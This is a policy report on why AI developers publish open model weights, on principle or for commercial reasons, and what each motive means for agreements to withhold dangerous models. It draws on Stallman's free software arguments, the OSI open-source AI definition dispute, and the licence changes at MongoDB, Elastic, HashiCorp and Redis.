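# Principled and commercial commitments to open AI weights, and what each means for agreements between developers

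## Open weights, two kinds of commitment, and what an agreement would ask

Meta had for some years published AI models for anyone to download. On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Six days later OpenAI, which had long kept its language models private, released two for free download and described their testing in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

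Each company may have changed its mind about whether openness is right, or only about how much openness benefits its business. The difference matters for any agreement between AI developers to hold back dangerous models, because developers who release weights on principle may be persuaded by quite different offers from those who do so for commercial reasons.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

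A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer sets them by running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the numbers along the way, a process called training. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, the code to run it and enough computing power can run the model.

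Most of the leading American developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send in text and get an answer back. Because the customer never holds the model, the developer can watch what people ask, refuse some requests, close an account or switch the model off. A developer that publishes open weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model, and loses all of those powers. A July 2024 report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described the trade-off. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to the developer. Speakers of a language that the developer neglected can train the model further on their own texts (fine-tuning), for far less than it costs to build one. Somebody else can use fine-tuning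 to remove the model's refusals to help with an attack, and pass the altered copy on.

"Open source" is a stricter label than "open weights", and a disputed one. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the required information about training data, though a Swiss public consortium has published weights, data and training code together. Company executives often say "open source" when they mean open weights. This confusion matters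 little for limiting dangerous releases, because the weights alone are enough to misuse a model.

Nobody can take back model weights once they are released. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere. The same outlet's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised an archiving effort and moved more than 5,000 of them to another platform. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Even *Open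 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies opposed to restrictions, published by the chipmaker Nvidia, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

NTIA adds the qualification that legal takedown requests are more effective against very large models than against those that fit on a laptop, because very large models usually run in commercial data centres. Takedowns might reduce how many people use a dangerous model, but they would not recover the file from someone who means harm and has the hardware. A developer can publish a withheld model later, but it cannot fully withdraw one it has published.

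### Openness as a conviction and as a business

In this report, a principled commitment is a policy of openness that a developer holds because it thinks openness is right, and keeps even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A commercial commitment is one that a developer holds because it is profitable, and drops or revises when it no longer is. Both definitions depend on how the developer acts under pressure. If a founder sincerely argues for freedom but withholds the next model's weights when money runs short, the company's commitment was commercial under these definitions.

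People who take a threshold position favour openness in general but accept that developers should withhold any model above a stated level of danger. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took this position in July 2026, when he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open models, similarly calls for openness "grounded in demonstrated safety". A threshold can accompany either kind of commitment, since a developer may open its models below the threshold on principle or for profit.

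A company can profit from giving away an expensive product if doing so raises demand for something else it sells. The programmer Joel Spolsky gave what has become the standard account in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software. Two products are complements if people tend to buy them together, as with cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company therefore wants the complements of whatever it sells to be as cheap as possible, and they get cheapest when many competitors offer versions that buyers cannot tell apart. Economists call such a product a commodity, and Spolsky advised companies to commoditize their complements.

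Suppose a customer will spend $30 in total on an AI model and a service built around it, such as an app that connects the model to her calendar and accounts. If the model costs $20, the service company can earn $10. If the model is free, the service company can earn up to $30, though competition may force its price down. The possible extra $20 per customer may make it worthwhile for the service company to build a model and give it away. A company that makes its money by selling the model loses the same $20.

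In the example, it makes no difference to the service company who publishes the free model, as long as somebody does. The model only has to be good enough that the customer will not pay $20 for a better one.

Spolsky used the idea to explain why large companies were spending heavily on open-source software. IBM was turning into a consulting business, and consulting sells better when the software is cheap. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell servers. Gwern Branwen's longer essay on the pattern, *Laws of Tech*, points out that fostering competition in a neighbouring layer is also defensive, because it prevents a monopolist from arising there and raising prices later. That motive would be harder to satisfy than the wish for a cheap input, since a low price today doesn't protect against a high one in five years.

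The 2002 essay is weaker evidence about motives than its fame suggests. Spolsky mostly inferred companies' motives from who stood to profit. He admitted that his Netscape story was shaky, and thought it more likely that the managers there had gone along with their programmers, whose plan happened to suit the business. Sun Microsystems is a more awkward case, because anyone who predicted its conduct from its revenue would have been wrong. Sun sold hardware, yet it promoted Java, a language meant to let the same program run on any machine, which made Sun's own machines easier to replace. Spolsky attributed this to hatred of Microsoft.

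### Telling the two apart

As long as openness requires little sacrifice, developers who release weights on principle and those who do so for commercial reasons publish the same kinds of files and make similar public statements. An outsider can watch three things to tell them apart.

The most informative evidence of whether a commitment is principled or commercial is what the developer does when openness becomes costly, for example when a rival builds a business on its free model or investors ask why it gives away what others sell. If the developer keeps publishing weights at a real loss, that is good evidence of principle, but not proof, because a company may accept losses for years in the hope of a later return. This evidence is also unavailable until openness becomes costly.

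Which models a developer opens can also help show its motive. A developer that publishes its weaker models and sells its best may be protecting revenue, or it may sincerely hold a threshold position and withhold its strongest model because it is the most dangerous. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI kept its most advanced models closed when it released the two open ones. The test is whether the developer also keeps a valuable but harmless model closed, since danger could not be the reason for withholding that one.

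A company's stated reasons can also be compared with its conduct over time. If a company defends open release one year on grounds of freedom, the next on national competitiveness and later on security, but publishes the same sort of model throughout, those reasons probably did not produce the policy. Another company may keep praising openness in the same words while it publishes less and less. Either its principle has given way to something else, or it always had a threshold that it had not mentioned. A threshold announced in advance, with a stated test, deserves more credit than one revealed only when the company has something lucrative to protect.

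In practice, most developers have both kinds of reason. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be careful* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Zuckerberg from the year before, arguing that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and remarking that releasing Meta's models did not undercut its revenue as it would for a company that sells access. The two claims are compatible. Within a company, researchers who want to publish, a finance department that wants to sell, and a founder with a grievance against a competitor can also all back the same release and then disagree about the next one.

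The July 2026 letter shows how little a public statement settles about a company's commitment to open weights. In three pages, its signatories appealed to competition, customers' control over their own systems, American leadership and safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, so none had much to lose. Nvidia sells chips, which complement every model. Within days Google and OpenAI had signed too, although both offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. They risked little by signing, because the letter presents arguments and requests to policymakers but doesn't commit any signatory to publish anything.

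Axios observed that a company's source of income helps to predict its view of open weights. This applies to sceptics too. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denied. An argument that suits a company's financial interests may still be sincere and correct, but it isn't evidence of what the company would do if its position lost it money.

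*Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a more useful standard. It explains how policymakers can make their intentions credible by sending costly signals, meaning pledges whose makers will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if they back down. The same reasoning applies to companies. An open developer could send a costly signal by contract, for instance by promising customers the weights of its next model and accepting a penalty if it failed to deliver. A developer that promised to withhold its weights could also bind itself this way.

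### What an agreement would ask

In a coordination agreement, developers accept limits on release on condition that others do too. The condition is there because withholding a dangerous model achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable one a few months later. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. It adds that most of the capable open models are Chinese.

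Such an agreement could call for an open developer to withhold a model's weights altogether. The developer could still sell access through an API, which may even be better business for a company whose commitment to open weights is commercial. But someone who thinks people ought to hold the tools they depend on wants to avoid having access only on the developer's terms.

An agreement could make the milder demand that developers delay release. NTIA describes staged release, in which a developer first gives the weights to vetted researchers and widens access as the researchers learn about the risks. Delay is compatible with the principle of openness, but it can ruin the business case. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. A company that had to wait six months might release a model that other open models had already surpassed.

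Or the agreement could require developers to test models before release and act on the results. Open models are harder to test than closed ones because the tester has to account for how others might modify them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for analysis of the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, and acknowledges that there is not yet a rigorous way to estimate the worst case. OpenAI tried a version of this analysis before its 2025 open-weight release by training the larger model to be dangerous.

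The parties would also have to agree on what counts as failing. One possible standard is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Applied strictly, once any developer had published a dangerous model, this standard would pass every later model of equal danger, because each would add little risk. NTIA, which adopted the standard, warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. Amodei's answer is that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part.

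Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request concerns how fast companies build models. Limits on publishing weights would be narrower and would fall mainly on companies that publish them.

A commitment can be bargained with if the developer will change its conduct in return for something, such as money, access to chips, relief from a regulation or matching restraint by a competitor, and will keep to the change. A developer that withholds a model because it was alarmed by its own test results has not struck a bargain, since it would have done the same without an agreement. A developer that stops publishing because it is no longer profitable has not struck one either, and it may start again when market conditions change. Keeping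 to the change matters at least as much as making it, because weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall. If a company is paid to withhold a model and publishes it a year later when the payments end, the agreement has only delayed the release by a year.

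## Free software, open source and the 2024 dispute over open-source AI

People defended openness as a right long before anyone published model weights. In the 1980s, the programmer Richard Stallman developed the strictest version of this argument for ordinary software, and he has restated it ever since. His texts are precise enough to show which terms a developer who shared his principle could accept in an agreement.

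### The four freedoms

Stallman traces his conviction to an experience with a printer, which he recalled in *Free Software*, a speech at New York University (Stallman, 2001). Around 1980 he worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, where programmers shared everything they wrote. Xerox gave the lab a laser printer that kept jamming. The programmers wanted it to alert whoever was waiting for a printout, but Xerox would not give them the source code, the human-readable text that a programmer needs to change a program. Stallman later asked a man at Carnegie Mellon University for a copy, but the man refused because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Stallman decided never to sign one for generally useful technical information.

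In January 1984 he left his job to write a free operating system called GNU. By "free" he meant liberty, not price. Under the definition in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
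- Freedom 3: to pass on their own modified versions.

The four freedoms are numbered from zero because Stallman's group added the freedom to run a program around 1990, after the other three, and considered it more basic. Anyone may sell free software, but no one may stop others from using it commercially. The freedoms must also be permanent, so a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence of a user who has done nothing wrong. The GNU Project considers all nonfree ways of distributing a program equally unethical, however close they come to meeting the definition.

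Stallman treats these as ethical claims because he thinks the issue is power. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he argues that people who run part of their lives through a program depend on whoever controls it. If the users don't control it, the developer does, and he calls that power unjust even when the developer never abuses it, though spying and hidden back doors make matters worse. He dislikes being asked about the "advantages" of free software, much as one might dislike being asked about the advantages of not being bossed around.

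Stallman's claim that it is unjust for users to depend on software they do not control can be disputed. People also depend on dentists and power stations they do not control, and few call this unjust. His best answer is a comparison with recipes, which cooks copy, change and share. Cooks would be outraged if someone sealed recipes in black boxes and prosecuted anyone who shared one. The comparison is persuasive for a small program but less so for an AI model, which is very expensive to train and which no user could write from scratch, although users can still copy and modify the finished weights cheaply.

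### The same code for different reasons

In 1998 some members of the free software community began using the term "open source" instead, and founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to promote it. They told business executives that software becomes more powerful and reliable when many people can inspect and improve it, and avoided arguments about justice.

The labels "free software" and "open source" cover almost the same programs, and supporters of each often work on them together. Stallman's reply, *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, therefore focuses on cases where the two groups would act differently. If a company writes an excellent program while keeping the source code secret, a pure open-source enthusiast is surprised that this worked and asks for a copy. A free software activist turns the program down and supports work on a free replacement. Stallman's other case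 is software that restricts what people can do with films and music. Some open-source supporters proposed to develop such software openly to make it more reliable. Stallman considers that worse, because the software would restrict users more effectively.

He also predicted that people won over by practical arguments would leave once somebody offered them a more convenient proprietary product. The software companies that later gave up open licences are a test of that prediction.

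Open source in this sense differs from a commercial commitment, because a programmer with nothing to sell may believe that open development produces better software. But that belief depends on facts, so new evidence could change it. Someone who defends open weights because they do more good than harm would have a reason to stop if a particular model did more harm than good, while a strict follower of Stallman would need a different kind of reason.

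### The Open Source AI Definition, clause by clause

OSI's older definition, written for programs, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. It was unclear what that form was for an AI model. People can alter the weights directly by fine-tuning, but nobody can read them like a program, and they depend heavily on the training data. OSI published its answer, version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024.

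The text opens with the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, which the Open Source Initiative derived from Stallman's four freedoms. The clauses that follow set out what a developer must supply so that people can exercise these freedoms.

The code clause requires developers to release all the code used to train and run the system, including the data-filtering programs, training settings and tests, under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). This is stricter than the old rule for software, which did not require developers to open the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program). OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that training code, unlike compilers, is not standardised.

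The parameters clause requires developers to release the weights and other settings under approved "terms". OSI avoided the word "licences" because courts have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights. A developer may require people who modify the model to release their versions on the same terms. To use the label "open source weights", a developer must also provide the training code and the data information.

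The data clause requires the developer to describe all the training data, including any that it cannot share, but does not require it to release the data. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the training data that is publicly available and any that others can get from third parties, even for a fee.

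The Open Source Initiative (OSI) chose not to require fully shareable training data, mainly for legal reasons. Privacy law protects medical records, copyright law may let a developer train on a text but not republish it, and a work can be in the public domain in one country and not in another. OSI argues that requiring fully shareable data would have confined open-source AI to a tiny niche. Volunteers in its consultation had also rated the training and data-processing code as more important for modifying a system than the data.

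This argument is good when applied to hospital records, but poor when a developer could lawfully share the data and would rather not. According to the answers, developers must share such data, but the definition requires only descriptions and lists. A developer could therefore keep a shareable dataset private and still claim to comply.

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and most of these came from research groups. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

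### Too loose for some, too strict for others

At least 20 organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, had endorsed the definition by the time of Cassel's article *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024). The definition dismayed many free software advocates. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes their central objection in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, arguing that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense.

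OSI replies that people who modify a finished model do not necessarily use its training data. Which side is right depends on the change a user wants to make. Fine-tuning is enough to give a model a new tone or teach it a new language. But users need the training data to find out whether somebody planted a hidden behaviour in it, or to rebuild the model without a particular source. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, wants users to have that second kind of control. *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, by FSF staff members Kooyman and Siewicz, says that users should be able to retrain a system from scratch and that the training data should be free.

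According to FOSS Force, the FSF does accept that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. The FSF would still call the resulting system nonfree, but using it could be excusable in the FSF's view. For a hospital's model trained on such records, the FSF and OSI therefore disagree mainly about the label.

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objected as much to the haste as to the content. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) complained that OSI had refused to write a definition that no existing system could meet, and so had fitted its standard to companies' existing practices. He admitted that he did not know whether requiring free training data was the only acceptable rule, and thought that a good answer would take at least a decade. Until then,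 he wanted OSI to call its text a recommendation, and he announced that he would run for its board to repeal the definition.

Others found the definition too strict, usually citing Llama. According to a summary of the criticism by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European open-source network, people had made thousands of modified versions of Llama without Meta's training code, so critics saw no reason to require it. OSI answers that without the code, outsiders cannot build on a system on equal terms with its developer. But, as Kühn notes, OSI never secured a trademark on "open source", so it cannot stop Mark Zuckerberg from using the term for Llama.

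OSI has not changed its definition to satisfy either side, and version 1.0 was still the current text in July 2026. In 2025, the FSF described its own criteria as unfinished, with no deadline.

Both OSI and the FSF hold that users must be free to run a system for any purpose, which matters more for an agreement on dangerous models than the dispute over data does.

### Why an acceptable-use clause breaks the principle

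Many developers who publish weights attach a list of forbidden uses, such as building weapons or spying on people. This violates freedom 0, even if the list is reasonable. In April 2026 the FSF applied this freedom to the "Responsible AI" licences, which ban uses such as surveillance and crime prediction. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree* quotes its statement.

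In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman gives practical and moral reasons for opposing such limits. He argues that a licence forbidding torture would achieve nothing, because the states that torture are the ones whose courts would have to enforce it. If every developer added a favourite ban, a system built from hundreds of programs would carry hundreds of bans, and users would give up and buy proprietary software. Morally, he compares a developer to a pen manufacturer, who should have no say over what people write, even though someone may use the pen to order a murder.

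Dropping such clauses would do little to weaken a safety agreement, because a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack with a downloaded model. The clauses may still restrain law-abiding companies, and a developer can cite them after an accident.

Freedoms 1 and 3 are harder to reconcile with safety. Under the GNU definition, a program may reject certain inputs and still be free, because users can remove the restriction and share the result. By the same logic, a developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests but must let users train the refusals away. Software on a device that runs only versions approved by the manufacturer does not meet the definition.

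Stallman does leave developers free to decide what a program can do. He writes that they have no obligation to add features that lend themselves to uses they disapprove of. A developer could therefore filter material on dangerous viruses out of the training data before release, which would limit what the model can do without restricting how people may use it.

### No duty to publish, but a problem with promising

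The four freedoms belong to people who have a copy of a program, and none of them obliges anyone to publish. Stallman states that someone who writes a program and uses it privately mistreats nobody, and only misses a chance to do good. So a developer who follows him can train a model, judge it too dangerous and leave it unpublished without breaking the principle.

An agreement consists of promises, and Stallman thinks it wrong to promise not to share. He calls keeping such a promise evil, and breaking it a lesser evil. The passage concerns people who accept proprietary software, but the reason he gave in his 2001 speech applies more widely. He said that technology exists to produce useful information for humanity, and that those who promise to keep it secret betray that purpose. *The GNU Manifesto* (Stallman 1985) is stricter, and derives from the Golden Rule a duty to share any program he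 likes with others who like it. On a literal reading, a developer may withhold a model but may not promise a competitor to do so. The other parties to an agreement also have little reason to rely on a promise if the developer who made it thinks it evil to keep.

Developers who share Stallman's objection to promising secrecy could still limit the release of some models. His refusal covers "generally useful" technical information, and he said he would have agreed to keep something from a hated enemy. A model built only to design toxins would fall outside the rule, though a general model that can both attack and repair computer systems probably would not. The developer of a general model could announce its own policy of withholding models that fail a stated test for as long as others do the same, without promising anyone secrecy. Legislation could also restrict release without requiring such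 a promise. The GNU Project accepts that governments sometimes restrict the export of programs and that developers cannot override them; it asks only that developers not write nontrivial restrictions of this kind into their licences. A developer who shares this view might obey a law against publishing a certain model but refuse to sign a contract not to publish it.

### The objection to hosted services

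A company that withholds its weights usually sells access to the model on its own servers. Stallman's separate objection to this, in *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, is that people who use someone else's server for work they could do on their own machine lose control of that work. The operator sees their data and can change the program at any time. Publishing the server's software would not help them, because they would still be using the operator's copy. His clearest example is machine translation, which people now also use chatbots for. He does not object to renting a server if the user decides what runs on it, so using a model too large for a laptop could still be acceptable.

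Stallman (2023) applied both objections to language models in a message to a GNU mailing list. He wrote that weights help control how a system behaves, so they ought to carry a free licence. The models he had heard of were either secret and available only through a server, or published under licences that restricted freedom 0.

The FSF's dealings with Anthropic show how much this narrows the freedom to keep a model private. Anthropic's training data apparently included a biography of Stallman to which the FSF holds the copyright (Suber, 2026, *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License Due to Copyright Concerns*). The FSF urged the company to give every user the complete model, along with its training data, settings and code, as quoted in Briefly's *FSF urges AI vendors to liberate LLMs*. For a service open to the public, that would amount to publishing the weights. The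 permission to keep a model private is therefore most secure when the developer does not offer the model to anyone.

### Which terms such a developer could accept

If developers had to withhold a model's weights but could go on selling hosted access to it, a developer who followed Stallman would have to refuse to sell that access and would earn nothing from the model. Such a developer might reasonably prefer not to train it.

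Delaying release would be acceptable, since a model that nobody has received has no users to wrong. Staged release is harder to justify. If the developer first gives the weights to vetted researchers on condition that they keep them secret, it distributes copies without freedom 2 and asks the researchers for the same promise that Stallman refused to make. If it sets no condition, any of them may publish the weights. Outside testers could instead work on the developer's machines. Stallman does not object when people use a project's servers to do that project's work, and testing a model for its developer seems to count as such work.

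The developer could also accept tests before release and agree to withhold any model that exceeds a stated level of danger. It could not accept a power to revoke licences after release, because the freedoms must be permanent. It would probably also resist a duty to track down copies. An essay on the GNU Project's website compares the policing of software copies to Soviet censorship and argues that attempts to block sharing lead to the same harsh methods whatever the motive.

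Money is unlikely to buy any of the refused terms. Anthropic had agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with copyright holders, but the FSF declared that if it took part in such a lawsuit and found its rights violated, it would ask for user freedom as compensation, as *Free Software Foundation takes hardline stand on AI training rights* (2026) reports. The foundation gave up little by declaring this, because it also admitted that it could not afford a long legal fight.

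## Software companies that gave up open-source licences

Stallman expected people who valued open code for practical reasons to abandon it once something more convenient came along. Several companies that had built their businesses on open code abandoned it for revenue rather than convenience. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018. Four of these companies, MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, publicly explained why, and researchers have since measured some of what followed.

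### How a company closes an open project

All four companies make software that runs on servers, such as databases. Young companies of this kind often give their programs away under an open-source licence, so that programmers can try them without asking for a budget. Some of the programmers' employers later pay for support, extra features, or a copy that the company runs for them.

If the program becomes popular, a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power, such as Amazon Web Services, or AWS) may start selling it as a service too, which open-source licences allow. The cloud provider already has the data centres and customers, and may spend little on developing the program. The company that wrote the program then has to compete with a service built on its own work, and explain this to its investors.

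A company cannot withdraw the licence from versions it has already published, but it can relicense the program by publishing later versions on different terms. It needs rights over all the code to do this, including code written by outsiders, so companies often ask contributors to sign an agreement that transfers their copyright or grants the company broad rights. Everyone may then use the code on the open terms, but only the company may also sell it on proprietary terms, which one speaker called "asymmetry", according to LWN, a news site about free software. Such agreements matter less under permissive licences, such as the one Redis used, because those let anybody build a restricted product on the code.

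People who reject the new terms can start a fork, an independent continuation of the project from its last open version.

Meshed Insights' *The Rights Ratchet Model* (2021) treats this sequence as a business model. A company uses openness to win users, turns some of them into customers, gradually removes rights while blaming freeloaders, and finally goes proprietary or is sold. The presentation named seven companies that were probably on this path, including Redis, which gave up the open licence on its main program nearly three years later. The prediction was good, but it doesn't show that Redis had planned the change from the start. Founders may intend to stay open and then come under pressure from investors who never shared that intention.

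### Four changes of licence

| Company and program | Relicensed | Old licence | New licence | Fork | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB (database) | October 2018 | AGPL | SSPL | None that became popular | None |
| Elastic (Elasticsearch, a search engine) | February 2021 | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Added the AGPL as an option, August 2024 |
| HashiCorp (Terraform, which sets up cloud servers) | August 2023 | MPL 2.0 | BSL 1.1 | OpenTofu, August 2023 | None |
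| Redis (database) | March 2024 | BSD | RSALv2 or SSPL | Valkey, March 2024 | Added an open-source option, May 2025 |

MongoDB's old licence, the AGPL, already required anyone who ran a modified version as a public service to publish the modifications. MongoDB replaced it with a stricter licence of its own, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The SSPL requires anyone who sells the database as a service to publish all the software that runs the service, including the tools for monitoring, backup and hosting (MongoDB, *Server Side Public License FAQ*). A cloud provider is unlikely to publish all that, so in practice it must buy a commercial licence or stop selling the service. MongoDB (2018) justified the change by saying it had spent roughly $300 million on research and development over a decade, while cloud vendors captured the value and contributed little. It also conceded in the FAQ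 that the new licence "obviously" helped its business. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise the SSPL as open source.

Zaitsev (2018), in *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change*, accepted that MongoDB was within its rights but thought that making the change effective immediately was disrespectful to users. The new terms also covered later fixes for old versions, so users who stayed on the AGPL could not get those fixes. No popular fork emerged, according to Fast Wonder Blog's *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (2025). AWS sells its own MongoDB-compatible database.

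Elastic's complaint was about AWS, which had sold a product named Amazon Elasticsearch Service since 2015. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote in *Amazon* that customers took the product for a joint venture, and Elastic had sued over the name. In January 2021 Elastic announced that versions from 7.11 onwards would carry the new licences, saying it wanted to stop cloud providers from selling its software without contributing. About a week later, AWS promised in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* to maintain a fork, and reminded readers that Elastic had said in 2018 that it would never change the licence of this code.

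In August 2024 Banon announced that users could again choose an open-source licence, the AGPL. He wrote that Elastic had known in 2021 that a fork would follow and that the plan had worked, because Amazon was now "fully invested" in its fork and the confusion had mostly gone. His account fits what he had complained about three years earlier, though a founder has good reason to describe a reversal as a success. If he is right, the fork made it safe for Elastic to open its code again. However, the AGPL option covers only the free part of the code, and it imposes more obligations on companies that run a modified version as a service than Elastic's original Apache licence did.

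HashiCorp moved Terraform and its other products to the Business Source License (BSL). The terms, reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Business Source License*, let anyone use the software in production except to offer customers a hosted or embedded product that competes with HashiCorp's. Each release reverts to the old open licence after four years. In Runtime's *HashiCorp closes a door*, co-founder Armon Dadgar doubted that "asking them politely" would change competitors' behaviour, given their incentives. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals then signed a public manifesto asking HashiCorp to return to an open licence. HashiCorp did not, and a group of Terraform's users launched OpenTofu 15 days after the licence change.

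Redis promised in a 2018 blog post that its main program would always keep the BSD licence. In March 2024 it replaced that licence with a choice of two restrictive ones. In ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete"*, Messick, a Redis representative, said the company could not otherwise compete with Amazon and Google. He described a large American company that had used Redis for years and had just discovered that it was paying Google for it. Microsoft continued to offer its hosted version in partnership with Redis, while Amazon and Google backed Valkey, which appeared eight days after the change. In May 2025 Redis added an open-source option, and its chief executive admitted that the restrictive licences had damaged the company's relationship with its community.

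Elastic and Redis both promised in writing to keep their open licences, then broke the promise when keeping it became expensive. A promise from such a company to withhold a model would be no safer if it were made only in a blog post. The licences on versions already published stayed in force because they were legal grants that the companies could not take back.

### Who paid for the forks

Foster also examined who wrote the code before and after each licence change. She counted commits (the individual changes programmers submit to a project) and traced the employers of everyone who had made more than a handful.

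Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose. Elastic's regular staff contributors wrote 96% of the new lines in Elasticsearch in both the year before the licence change and the year after. For HashiCorp's Terraform, the figures were 93% and 90%. Redis relied much more on outsiders. In its last open year, 12 regular contributors from other companies made 54% of the commits and six Redis employees made 28%, although the employees added more lines. In the six months after the change, no outsider made as many as five commits. Valkey, an open-source fork of Redis, had 29 regular contributors in its first six months, and 18 of them had previously worked on Redis.

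*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compared the year before relicensing with the year after for MongoDB, Terraform, Elastic's Kibana and Schema Registry. It found that activity mostly held steady or declined modestly, with no mass departure of outside core contributors. This is compatible with what happened at Redis, which was not in the sample. In all four projects, the company's own staff made most of the commits.

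The forks also relied on paid staff. In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the new lines of code. OpenTofu had 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations, none of whom had previously worked on Terraform. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of its new code. Of Valkey's 29 regular contributors, 13 worked for Amazon, and others worked for Huawei, Ericsson and Google.

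AWS defended its fork by appealing to software freedom, but it also said it needed an open version for its own services. These forks kept the code open largely because other companies profited from open code. The software may therefore remain just as available after one company abandons its commercial commitment, if a richer company still benefits from keeping it open.

### Whether closing paid, and whether forks forced a return

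The companies expected to earn more after relicensing. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) looked for evidence that they did in the public accounts of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, the company behind Schema Registry. Revenue continued to rise after relicensing, at about the same rate as before in the companies that had figures for both periods. MongoDB's market value rose sharply, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time.

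These results are weak evidence either way. They cover only four companies, three of which were clients of RedMonk, and nobody knows how the companies would have done under their old licences. If competition from cloud providers was about to slow a company's growth, steady growth after the licence change was a success.

One company did report a large gain from a milder restriction. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) describes Buoyant, which employed all the maintainers of Linkerd, an open networking program. In February 2024 Buoyant left the source code open but reserved the stable, ready-to-run packages for its customers. Eight months later it said it had doubled its recurring revenue, become profitable and hired more people to work on the open project. Apparently many users would rather pay than assemble the software themselves.

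It is harder to establish how much the forks influenced the companies. Redis lost its outside contributors and partly returned to open source in a little over a year. Elastic had few outside contributors to lose and took three and a half years to return, by which time it was content for Amazon to develop its fork separately. HashiCorp faced a fork and did not return. MongoDB did not return either, but it never faced a popular fork. This pattern suggests that a fork puts most pressure on a company when it takes away people whose work the company needs, but with four cases that is only a plausible guess.

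### Forking a model

Published weights stay available after the developer closes or relicenses the next model, as old versions of software do. But old server software becomes risky to run as people find security holes that nobody fixes, which gives users a reason to move on. An old model falls behind newer ones, yet it can still do everything it could at release, including anything dangerous.

A model developer also risks less from losing outside contributors when it stops publishing weights. Outsiders fine-tune copies of a model but seldom help build the next one, so the developer needs no agreement with them and loses few collaborators. Elastic and HashiCorp were in a similar position because their own staff wrote nearly all of their code, whereas Redis relied more on outside contributors.

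The greatest difference is the cost of continuing development. If OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors had each worked on it full time for $300,000 a year, the bill would have been about $9 million. The real cost was probably far lower, since many of them made only a few changes. Volunteers could do the same work more slowly, because programmers can improve a program one small change at a time.

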